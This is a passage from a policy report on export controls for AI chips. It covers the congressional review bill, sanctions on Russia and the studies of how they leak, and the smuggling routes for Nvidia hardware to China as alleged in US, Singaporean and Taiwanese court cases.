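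The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a role in approving the sales. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it on 19 December 2025, eleven days after the H200 announcement. The bill was modelled on the procedure for foreign arms sales and covered chips at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that chipmakers would still apply to the Commerce Department, but the department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences. Congress could then block a licence by passing a joint resolution.

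Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The approved version would also ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

The review power is limited because a president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale he wanted. It has never blocked an arms sale this way. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, which is 31 and 11 short of two-thirds. The notices might still change what officials approve. The licences for Tencent and Alibaba caused an outcry only when Mast used a special power to publish the records, six months after the last licence. Under his bill, Congress would have known about such sales in advance.

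By 4 December 2026, leaders of both chambers of Congress had agreed to attach three bills to the defence bill: the Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act on tracking chips, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines. In the final version of the MATCH Act, negotiators replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement for US permission. The White House had added language on overseas data centres to the Overwatch Act but had not endorsed the three bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

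Reports differ on how long the Overwatch Act would keep the best chips from China. Lau and colleagues describe the ban in a revised text as permanent. Eastland, writing a few days later, says it would last at least 18 months for chips of Blackwell's class. If she is right, the ban could expire before the date Trump suggested in November, when he said China might have Blackwells in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced chips. The ban would not cover the H200, which falls below its limit, so licence review would be the main check on further sales.

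### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. BIS had issued its rule on Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres three days earlier, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's official account, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, and Trump asked China to buy more from American farmers.

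Trump and Xi announced no change to the H200 terms, the November rule or Beijing's limits on imports. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the truce still expires on 10 January 2027, the date they had set in September. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told the newspaper that farm trade was much easier to advance than chips, and that both sides might want to start with something they could deliver. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which will leave them only a few weeks to extend the truce.

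## Russia: denial since 2022

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States cut off most sales of chips, computers and telecommunications equipment to Russia. No other economy of Russia's size now faces so wide a ban. American courts had punished companies for supplying Russian weapons laboratories in the 1990s, but civilian buyers in Russia could still order Nvidia's best accelerators until the invasion.

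BIS also wrote a foreign direct product rule covering all of Russia and exempted countries that adopted similar controls. *Russia Shifting Import Sources Amid U.S. and Allied Export Restrictions* (2023), from the Washington policy group Silverado, counts 37 allies and partners in the coalition. The coalition includes the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so China was the only country making advanced chips that stayed out.

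Many companies stopped supplying Russia altogether. Intel, AMD and Dell suspended deliveries within about a week, and Nvidia followed in March. TSMC stopped making chips for Russian designers, including the Baikal and Elbrus processors that the Russian government had hoped would replace Intel's. When the US government told Nvidia in August 2022 that it needed a licence to send A100s and H100s to China and Russia, the company said it no longer had Russian customers.

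The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan later agreed on a list of 50 "common high priority" goods, which Russia needs for its weapons. Each entry is a six-digit customs code, so customs officers anywhere can recognise it and researchers can follow it in trade statistics. But the codes are broad, and one covers processors and controllers of every kind, from those in washing machines to those in data centres. Most studies of leakage use these codes, so they mainly measure ordinary chips and parts and reveal little about AI accelerators.

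### Chips for weapons

A guided missile needs a modest number of cheap chips, few enough for a courier to carry in a bag. Russia has to import these chips, and researchers disagree about how far those imports fell. Because Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, researchers either add up the exports to Russia that other countries report or use unofficial copies of Russian customs records, which are fairly complete only up to 2023.

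*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), produced at the KSE Institute in Kyiv, used the first method. Reported shipments of the 50 goods fell to well under half of their pre-war level in early 2022. Chinese sales brought a partial recovery by the end of that year, but total imports stayed down by more than half for a long period. The tracker's second edition (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) put China's share at 75–85%, up from 25–30% before the war.

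| Tier of the list | Goods | Supply since the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits | Hong Kong became the main source, but sent less than the Netherlands alone had |
| 2 | Wireless, satellite navigation and passive electronic parts | Some Western network gear may have come through Central Asia |
| 3.A | Other electronic parts, navigation equipment, cameras | Mostly Chinese, with a surge from India in 2024 |
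| 3.B | Bearings, optics and other mechanical parts | Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand replaced much of the Western supply |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Russia pays well above world prices |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools | The only tier in which imports rose, mainly from China |

Studies that use Russian records show more leakage. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) compared imports of goods that a supplier country had banned with imports of goods it had not, before and after the invasion. Imports of the banned goods from those countries fell by 62% relative to the rest. Imports of the same products from friendly countries such as China and Turkey rose by nearly 150%, and almost all of the increase was goods made elsewhere and rerouted. Imports of sanctioned products fell by 27% overall, but the study found no fall for critical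 weapons components.

*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) found that for 73% of the products on the high-priority list, countries outside the coalition had fully replaced the lost Western supply by 2023, and the dollar value of Russia's imports had risen. *Russia Monitor* (Astrov, 2024) estimated that in 2023 Russia obtained between 60% and 170% of its 2021 levels.

The KSE figures probably exaggerate the fall. The United Arab Emirates, a known transit point, reports no usable data, and Risinger and his co-authors found signs that China and Hong Kong underreport shipments to Russia. They acknowledge that their method undercounts evasion. Their figures do extend into 2025, when the better Russian records are no longer available. All these studies are consistent with a collapse in direct trade. By November 2023, EU exports of high-priority and economically critical goods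 to Russia were at 2% of their pre-war value, according to EconPol (2024).

Russia paid higher prices for the goods it obtained. Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that the prices of strategic products rose by 122%, mainly because the remaining sellers raised their margins. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that in 2025 Russia paid China about 300% more than China's other customers did. Across all of Russia's suppliers, though, the premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war. Non-Chinese sellers charged Russia little or nothing extra in the two largest tiers, which lowered the average. The Chinese premium was smallest for chips and wireless parts and much higher for machine tools. Customs data give only an average price per item, so part of any premium may reflect Russia buying better models.

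Even quadrupling the price of chips would do little to stop missile production. If a missile costs $1 million and contains $5,000 worth of chips, the increase adds $15,000, or 1.5%. Lower quality may matter more. Before the war, Western goods cost 78% more on average than the same types of product from the countries that have since replaced Western suppliers, which suggests that Russia is now buying lower-quality goods. Still, Ukrainian authorities regularly find Western parts in Russian weapons.

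The controls did more harm to ordinary industry than to weapons programmes. Egorov and colleagues found that companies that had relied on the banned imports lost 14% of their revenue compared with other Russian firms, and those in science and technology lost about 20%. Suppliers to the military also lost revenue. Weapons programmes still got chips, but faced higher costs, some delay and probably lower quality.

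### The EU's tools against resale

The EU's bans apply to people and companies under its jurisdiction. Because the EU has no equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule, it has to act through the European seller or penalise the foreign buyer once a chip has left for Dubai or Hong Kong.

Since March 2024, European exporters of high-priority goods and some other sensitive items have had to include a contract clause forbidding resale to Russia. Sales to close partners such as the United States and Japan are exempt. The contract must provide a remedy, such as a penalty or the right to cancel, and the exporter must report any breach it learns of. But the clause binds only the first buyer. If a distributor in Turkey sells to a second dealer who resells to Russia, the exporter has no contract with that dealer and may never learn of the sale. The exporter also has little commercial reason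 to investigate a distributor that pays on time.

The EU's 14th sanctions package, of June 2024, went further (Ukrainska Pravda, *EU adds new anti-circumvention tools to 14th package of sanctions against Russia*, 2024). European parent companies must make every effort to keep their foreign subsidiaries from undermining the sanctions, and sellers of battlefield goods must assess the risk that a customer will pass them to Russia. It is much harder to prove that a company made too little effort than to prove that it shipped a banned chip.

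The EU also lists foreign firms that supply Russia and tightens controls on exports to them. According to Mail.ru's *Банки, энергетика, туризм*, the 19th package, of October 2025, named 45 companies, including 12 in China and Hong Kong, three in India and two in Thailand. The 20th, adopted on 23 April 2026, added 60 more in Russia and five other jurisdictions. European suppliers refuse to sell to a listed company, but its owners can register a new one faster than the 27 member governments can agree to list it.

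In the April package, the EU also used for the first time a power, created in 2023, to ban exports of particular goods to a whole country. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens sanctions on Russia’s ‘shadow fleet,’ energy trade loopholes* reports that the EU stopped sales of computer-controlled machine tools and radios to Kyrgyzstan. The National Law Review's *EU's 20th Russia Sanctions Package* says it did so because Kyrgyz imports of controlled EU goods had risen by about 800% since before the war, and re-exports to Russia by about 1,200%. A ban on a whole country is harder to evade by changing a company's name. But Kyrgyzstan is a small economy with little power to retaliate, and the EU has not used the power against China or Hong Kong, which supply far more of what Russia needs.

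On 12 October 2026 the EU made its largest single addition to its sanctions list since the invasion, naming 826 companies in Russia's military industry and 743 of their chief executives, according to The Legal 500's *The Biggest EU Sanctions Package Has Been Adopted* (2026). Many of the companies work in electronics and semiconductors. The EU froze the assets of those listed and barred Europeans from supplying them. But direct sales of sensitive goods had nearly vanished three years earlier, and listing more Russian buyers does little to stop sales through distributors in Hong Kong.

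On 25 November, the EU tightened export restrictions on another 15 Russian entities. The Brussels Times' *Russia's military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* reports that the EU also removed one organisation that had stopped the conduct behind its listing and promised not to trade sensitive goods with Russia. Listing can therefore change a supplier's behaviour, at least when the supplier values European trade more than Russian trade.

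The EU writes these rules, but each member state runs its own customs, investigations and prosecutions. Until recently, breaking sanctions was a crime in some member states and only an administrative offence in others. A 2024 EU law required all of them except Denmark, which has an opt-out, to make serious breaches criminal by May 2025. For the gravest offences, the maximum fine for companies must be at least 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million. Making penalties more alike helps only if prosecutors bring cases. A dishonest exporter can still ship goods through the member state with the fewest inspectors, and the evidence may be spread across three or four others.

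### Accelerators for data centres

A buyer cannot carry a training cluster in a bag, and the payments for one are large enough for banks to notice.

Russia's best-known AI supercomputers date from before the invasion. In November 2021 the TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers, included three built by the internet company Yandex (Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov) and two by the state-controlled bank Sberbank. Based on the companies' descriptions, the Yandex machines and Sberbank's newer one, Christofari Neo, contain about 4,500 A100s in total, equivalent to roughly 1,400 H100s by TPP. The companies do not publish a current total, and they may have bought more before supplies stopped or through intermediaries since.

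The largest reported shipment since then came through Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian drug company. *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (Lin, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) uses commercial trade records to trace 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers that the company exported to Russia between April and August 2024. Specifications for 998 of them listed Nvidia H100s. Two Russian trading companies bought the servers, according to The Decoder's *Indian company ships $300 million worth of AI servers to Russia*.

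The 998 eight-chip servers contained nearly 8,000 H100s, with more than five times the computing power of those four pre-war machines. In a single cluster running at a third of peak speed, they could perform the 10²⁵ operations needed to train a GPT-4-class model in about six weeks. The trade records do not show who finally received the servers or whether anyone put them in one place. The average price was $270,000 a server. Eight H100s alone would have cost $240,000 at $30,000 each, so the Indian exporter seems to have charged little or no premium, though the Russian traders may have added one.

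*NVIDIA AI Chips Are Ending Up in Russia via India* describes the shipments as legal because India has not joined the sanctions, but they were legal only under Indian law. The United States claims authority over such servers wherever they are, so re-exporting them to Russia required an American licence. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Shreya at the end of October 2024.

Pressure on banks may already have closed the route. In December 2023 President Joe Biden authorised sanctions against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry, and in July 2024 a senior Treasury official reportedly warned Indian banks. According to Risinger and colleagues, India's exports of tier 3.A goods to Russia reached $137 million in August and fell to $7 million in September. That tier includes a customs code for computer processing units, so Shreya's servers may account for much of the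 surge.

Supplies through such channels have since shrunk. Russian law has allowed "parallel imports", goods brought in without the manufacturer's consent, since 2022. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) reports an estimate by the Russian AI company Kodik that parallel imports of accelerator servers fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, and that delivery now takes six months instead of two. The estimate comes from a single firm, and participants in this trade have reason to hide it. If it is roughly right, parallel imports now supply almost no accelerators, since even 99 servers with eight chips each would bring in fewer than 800 a year.

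Besides sanctions, Russia faces power shortages and Ukrainian drone strikes on its data centres. Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi* puts Russia's data-centre capacity at 1.8 gigawatts, against 50.4 in the United States and 30.9 in China. The Moscow region was due to add only 66 megawatts in 2026, a third of the original plan, because the grid is short of power. In October Ukrainian drones hit Sberbank and Yandex sites that held roughly 11% of national capacity, and repairs may take six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

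Chips still seem to limit Russian AI more than electricity does. An H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling, so 66 megawatts could run some 44,000 of them, far more than Russia is known to have obtained. Other computing would compete for that electricity, but an operator with 8,000 H100s would need only 12 megawatts. Denial has left Russian developers with old or scarce hardware and a longer wait for more, but it has not stopped them from building models. Sberbank, for example, has kept releasing new versions of GigaChat.

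### Chinese chips and foreign data centres

China cannot easily supply Russia with accelerators as it has with ordinary chips, because Chinese companies want more accelerators than Chinese factories make. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* notes that Huawei aimed to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR accelerators in 2026 and that ByteDance alone had committed $5.6 billion to them. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, went to China in May 2026 to seek advanced chips. A person with knowledge of his talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive, Bryanski reports in *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia*.

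VTB, another large state bank, has begun testing Chinese accelerators. Its deputy chief executive, Vadim Kulik, said they worked well without major changes but were hard to import on an industrial scale (24 Канал's *Навіть чіпи замінили на китайські*). His complaint about imports is more informative than his praise, because VTB has an incentive to present its own project favorably.

Russian factories do not make substitutes for foreign advanced chips. Russia plans to reach 65-nanometre chipmaking by 2030, about 25 years after the leading manufacturers. CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a government working group proposed allowing foreign accelerators even in critical infrastructure systems, where the government wants domestic equipment, because there were no Russian ones.

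Russian companies could also use chips in other countries. The EU restricted AI and high-performance computing services to Russia in its 19th sanctions package, but Central Asia remains open to Russian firms. After the drone strikes, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets companies use data centres abroad with permission from the security services. On 26 November Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told Putin Sberbank and Yandex were welcome there.

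A month earlier the Kazakh bank Freedom Holding had announced an order for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 chips, which would be up to 2,400 chips at eight per server. There is no public evidence that a Russian company will use them, and the bank's founder, Timur Turlov, gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties with the country. Sberbank and Yandex have not said whether they will move any work abroad. The American licence rule of November 2026 on computing power in foreign data centres covers Russian customers as well as Chinese ones.

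## How chips are smuggled

Shreya Life Sciences sent its servers to Russia under its own name, and commercial trade records showed where they went. Sellers to China usually have to hide the destination, because American manufacturers may not fill a Chinese order for controlled accelerators without a licence. Since August 2025, US prosecutors have brought at least six cases over Nvidia hardware allegedly bound for China. The accounts below come from the court papers in those cases and are allegations except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

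### Finding an acceptable buyer

A smuggler first needs a company that American suppliers will sell to. In a Florida prosecution, that company was Janford Realtor, a Tampa firm that never handled a property deal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). It allegedly bought Nvidia chips from an Alabama electronics company whose owner, Brian Raymond, was part of the conspiracy. Prosecutors say Janford paid Raymond $2 million (Maruccia, 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). A sale between two American companies is not an export, so nobody needs a licence until the chips leave the country.

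The smuggling network in Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas-based investigation, also bought chips inside the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes straw buyers who told suppliers that the chips were for American customers, or for customers in countries that could receive them without a licence.

Two alleged organisers of one smuggling scheme worked for the seller, Super Micro, a large Californian server maker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who ran the Taiwan office. They allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. To get the orders past Super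 Micro's own controls, they and the buyer's executives allegedly prepared false records showing that the buyer would use the servers itself. The Wire China calculates that this customer accounted for 5% of Super Micro's revenue in those years. The buyer existed and paid its bills, so an outsider who checked only those things would have found nothing wrong.

### Transit countries, labels and dummy servers

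Until 19 November 2026 most sellers needed no licence to send accelerators to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, provided the buyer had no Chinese parent. A smuggler could therefore ship accelerators to one of these countries and falsely list it as the final destination. Greg Lui, who owns the Californian company Earthmade Computer, allegedly sent servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore and gave manufacturers false documents about the destination (NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*). In a separate case, three people allegedly conspired from mid-2023 to buy servers in California that were supposedly for a Thai company but bound for China (CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*).

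The Super Micro servers allegedly took a longer route. Many were assembled in the United States, shipped to the company's premises in Taiwan, and sent from there to the buyer in Southeast Asia. The buyer hired a logistics company to repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

Other smugglers changed the labels before export. In the Gatekeeper case, people working for one defendant allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company, "SANDKYAN", in American warehouses. The shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, gives "adapter modules" as another description. A customs officer who believes such a description has no reason to ask about an export licence.

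Once the servers are in China, the buyer has to explain why they are not in its warehouse. The alleged smugglers in the Super Micro case are accused of setting up thousands of non-working replicas for the company's August 2025 audit. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers.

Before the Commerce Department inspected the buyer's purchases that December, a broker named Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun and an associate loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them to the replicas, according to the indictment. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun then made false statements to the inspecting officer. Inspectors in the 1990s also relied on serial numbers to confirm that a supercomputer was in place, but a replica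 supercomputer would have been harder to pass off than a row of metal boxes.

### Resale and upkeep in China

In the larger cases, the organisers had customers before they placed the orders. The Super Micro defendants allegedly exchanged encrypted messages with brokers about how many servers to buy and which Chinese cities or sites to send them to. Other sellers advertise, and those in Beijing have little to fear from American law as long as they stay there. In November 2024, according to The Wire China, the founder of a Beijing start-up incubator, Su Di, showed his followers on the video app Douyin an Nvidia H200 board and said it was one of 200 that had just arrived.

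Nvidia usually replies that smuggling is not worthwhile. It told the Associated Press in March 2026 that diversion was "a losing proposition across the board" because the company provides no service or support for diverted systems. John Rizzo, a company spokesman, had earlier told Maruccia that data centres are too large and complex to build easily from smuggled products.

Smuggled chips are harder to keep running than chips bought with manufacturer support. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, and traced about half of them to faulty accelerators or their memory. A company with smuggled chips can't send broken parts back under a support contract, so it has to keep spares, find its own repairers and trace difficult faults without Nvidia's engineers.

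Chinese buyers can get banned Nvidia chips repaired. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were fixing them, and one said it handled up to 500 a month. Most of the court cases involve finished servers, which the buyer does not have to assemble. In October 2026 sellers were asking Chinese buyers for about three times the American price of an H200 server, which few would pay for a machine they could not keep running. For eight-chip servers, then, the lack of Nvidia's support looks like a drawback that buyers accept. Nvidia's argument that smuggled hardware is impractical without its support is stronger for its newer cabinets, which combine 72 accelerators with liquid cooling and need specialists to install. Nvidia also has a reason to play down the trade, since it earns the same revenue on a chip whether or not someone later diverts it.

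### The main American cases

| Case | Hardware and period | Value | Alleged route to China | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper (public December 2025) | H100s and H200s, October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million exported or attempted | US warehouses, Singapore and Malaysia; some chips went to Hong Kong | Alan Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025; prosecutors charged Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong |
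| Florida and Alabama (November 2025) | 400 A100s, October 2024 to January 2025; agents stopped 50 H200s and ten computers containing H100s | $3.89 million in payments from China | Malaysia and Thailand | Prosecutors charged four people |
| Super Micro (March 2026) | Servers with H100s, H200s and B200s, 2024–25 | $2.5 billion ordered; at least $510 million diverted | Taiwan, then another place in Southeast Asia | Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is a fugitive |
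| Earthmade (October 2026) | Servers, including some with H100s, 2023–24 | More than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Prosecutors charged Lui |

EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in these four cases and the Thai one. By 1 December 2026, the five cases had produced guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence. Liaw is due in court in May 2027, and Sun is due to be sentenced that September. Super Micro is not a defendant. It calls itself a victim of the scheme and has cut ties with the three men, according to Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*.

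The dollar values measure different things. Hsu's $160 million includes chips he tried to buy but did not get. He paid his supplier $53 million, and prosecutors think about $50 million worth of chips reached China, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*. Dennis's total of roughly $974 million in diverted hardware across the four cases includes the full $160 million. Counting only the $50 million lowers the total to about $864 million. The $510 million Super Micro figure could be much too low because it covers only about three weeks in the spring of 2025.

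Investigators found the schemes at different stages. In Florida, they stopped the third and fourth exports after the first two had gone through. In the Gatekeeper case, federal authorities detained equipment before it reached its buyers and seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. They charged Lui in October 2026, about three years after the alleged shipments began. The inspection at Super Micro took place at least seven months after the $510 million worth of servers had gone.

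In an earlier case, investigators arrested two people connected with ALX Solutions, a California company, in August 2025 over tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*). Much of the evidence came from phones. According to the department, a search of the company's office had turned up messages about sending chips to China through Malaysia.

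### Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, 2026), so its prosecutors have charged suspected smugglers with defrauding the server makers. The main defendants, who ran a group of companies called Aperia, allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the final user of the servers it bought. Another man, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that his company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep its servers and lease them to others (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chips case*). The claim was plausible because real cloud companies do this.

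An anonymous tip started the investigation, as tips from the trade had started more than half of the Cold War cases in the Commerce Department's study. Police arrested nine people in February 2025. The first charges covered about $390 million in transactions, according to CNA's *3 men accused of fraud linked to movement of Nvidia chips*. On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged Shi Bingzhe over 917 servers that two of his companies bought from Aperia, bringing the total charged to five people and six companies. The next hearing for Shi and his companies is on 4 January, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy*. Aperia's former chief executive, Alan Wei, and the Aperia companies are contesting all the charges.

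The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia. In March 2025 Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said he did not know for certain whether they had stayed there (CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips*). A fraud charge requires prosecutors to prove that the buyers lied to the suppliers, not that the servers reached China. In a related inquiry into the cloud company Megaspeed, Singapore has repeatedly asked the US government for help in getting information from Super Micro and says it has received little.

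Malaysia's trade ministry promised that month to act against any local company involved. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export high-performance American AI chips or send them through the country. A trader who sends such chips on to China without a permit now breaks Malaysian law as well as American law. But the permit system also relies on traders to declare what they are shipping.

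Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people on 24 August 2026, including one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro, according to Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). The case concerns 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and EconoTimes reports that 74 of the servers allegedly entered China. The prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan, surnamed Zhang, the "central figure". The indictment was the first known of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports (China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026)). As in the American Super Micro case, the manufacturers' compliance staff would have had to catch their own colleagues.

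### How many chips reach China

The table converts the dollar values in the American cases into numbers of chips and compares them with two outside estimates. Lui paid about $7.6 million for 27 H100 servers, or $281,000 each. The conversions assume that a server holds eight chips and costs that much, or up to $400,000 if it uses the newer B200, and that a single H100 or H200 costs $30,000.

| Basis | Period | Approximate number of chips |
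|---|---|---|
| Earthmade, $300 million | 2023–24 | 8,500 |
| Florida, completed exports | October 2024 to January 2025 | 400 |
| Gatekeeper, $50 million | October 2024 to May 2025 | 1,700 |
| Super Micro, $510 million | Late April to mid-May 2025 | 10,000–14,500 |
| Financial Times, at least $1 billion | Three months in mid-2025 | 16,000 |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand; median 140,000 |

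The four cases involve 21,000 to 25,000 chips, most of them from 2024 and 2025. This is a minimum, because prosecutors charge only what they think they can prove. The total also excludes the rest of the $2.5 billion Super Micro order, which would be 50,000 to 71,000 chips if every server went to China. The Singapore cases could add more than 7,000, though some of those servers may also appear in American cases.

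In July 2025, the Financial Times used evidence about sellers from contracts, company records and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of smuggled chips were sold in China in a single quarter. It reported a price there of about $489,000 for a server with eight B200s, so $1 billion would buy roughly 16,000 chips. The alleged Super Micro shipments took place partly in the same months and were worth half as much, so either one network supplied much of the market or the newspaper found only part of it.

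Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS, a Washington think tank, tried to estimate the whole trade in smuggled chips, including undetected shipments. They had to rely on reported deals and other partial evidence, so the top of their range is dozens of times the bottom. Even if their median is wrong by a large factor, it could still be closer to the truth than a count of court cases.

If smugglers did bring in 140,000 H100-class chips in 2024, that was a significant supply. Nvidia legally sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025. At an assumed $12,000 each, that is about 380,000 chips, but their combined arithmetic performance equals that of only 57,000 H100s. The smuggled chips would also outnumber the tens of thousands of H200s that had legally reached the mainland by November 2026.

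Domestic production is larger than smuggling. The dies that TSMC made for Huawei's accelerators could match up to 790,000 H100s, and Huawei aimed to make 750,000 of one Ascend model in 2026. A year of smuggling at CNAS's median estimate adds about 14% to the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's figures imply Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The smuggled chips would matter most to developers training large models, because the best American chips are hardest to replace for that work.

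Maruccia thought in late 2025 that the smuggling trade had effectively ended because Beijing had told companies to stop using foreign accelerators. Mainland sellers' asking prices a year later suggest that there was still demand.

### What a smuggler stands to gain

Suppose a smuggler buys 100 H200 servers for $300,000 each, slightly more than Lui paid for his H100 servers, and spends another $30,000 per server on freight, warehouses and brokers. The total cost is $33 million. The profit depends on the price in China, which rose from about $300,000 to $900,000 per server in the year to October 2026. In mid-2025 the Financial Times found that B200 servers sold there for around 50% more than in the United States.

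The last column shows the result if officials seize one consignment in ten before delivery, and one in ten leads to a conviction after delivery, with a fine of twice the profit. Hao Global faced a maximum fine of twice the gross gain.

| Price per server in China | Profit if nothing goes wrong | Seizure rate that wipes out the profit | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | −$3 million | None needed | −$6 million |
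| $450,000 | $12 million | 27% | $5.1 million |
| $900,000 | $57 million | 63% | $36.6 million |

Nobody knows the chance of being caught. The example's one in ten may be too high, because even if all the chips in the Earthmade, Gatekeeper and Florida cases had moved in 2024, they would be under 8% of the CNAS median for that year. The example also treats the whole chain as one business, although several intermediaries normally share the profit. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that Wei allegedly spent more than S$38 million (about US$29 million) of criminal proceeds on a house. If that was his profit on the $250 million of purchases in the early charges against him, his margin was about 12%.

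A fine may deter less than these figures imply, because some companies could not pay twice their gain. Dennis quotes the US attorney in Houston as saying that Hao Global had "virtually no assets". A smuggler may also lose little when goods are seized. Hsu and his company paid $53 million for their purchases but received more than $50 million from China to help fund them, so most of the money at risk seems to have come from the customers. Prison is the more serious threat, since conspiring to violate the export control act carries up to 20 years. But it threatens only defendants whom American courts can reach, and Chang has not been arrested.

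The US and Chinese governments both affect smugglers' profit margins. The H200's price rose while most of the licensed chips were stuck in Hong Kong. If China let them in, the price would fall and smuggling H200s might become unprofitable. Blackwell servers have no legal source in China, and sellers there were asking about $3 million each. At that price, a smuggler could lose most shipments and still make money.

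## Renting chips abroad: remote access and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can use Nvidia's best accelerators without importing them. It can, for example, rent a cluster in Malaysia, send its programs and data there, train a model and copy the result home. The chips never leave Malaysia, so there is no false customs declaration for investigators to find.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held training data for about 300 Nvidia servers that the engineers' employer had rented. In November the newspaper reported that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 server cabinets, containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips, for the Shanghai start-up INF Tech to use.

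The size of this trade is uncertain. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). But import figures do not show who uses the chips, and these countries also host American cloud companies and smugglers' transit warehouses. If the Malaysian servers each held eight H100s, the two deals together come to about 7,600 H100-equivalents, under 1% of the roughly one million that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. But reporters have probably found only a few of the deals.

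### A gap in export law

Export law covers goods, software and technology that someone ships or transmits. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the EAR, because the provider sends the customer none of these. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this advice as widely cited for cloud computing in general.

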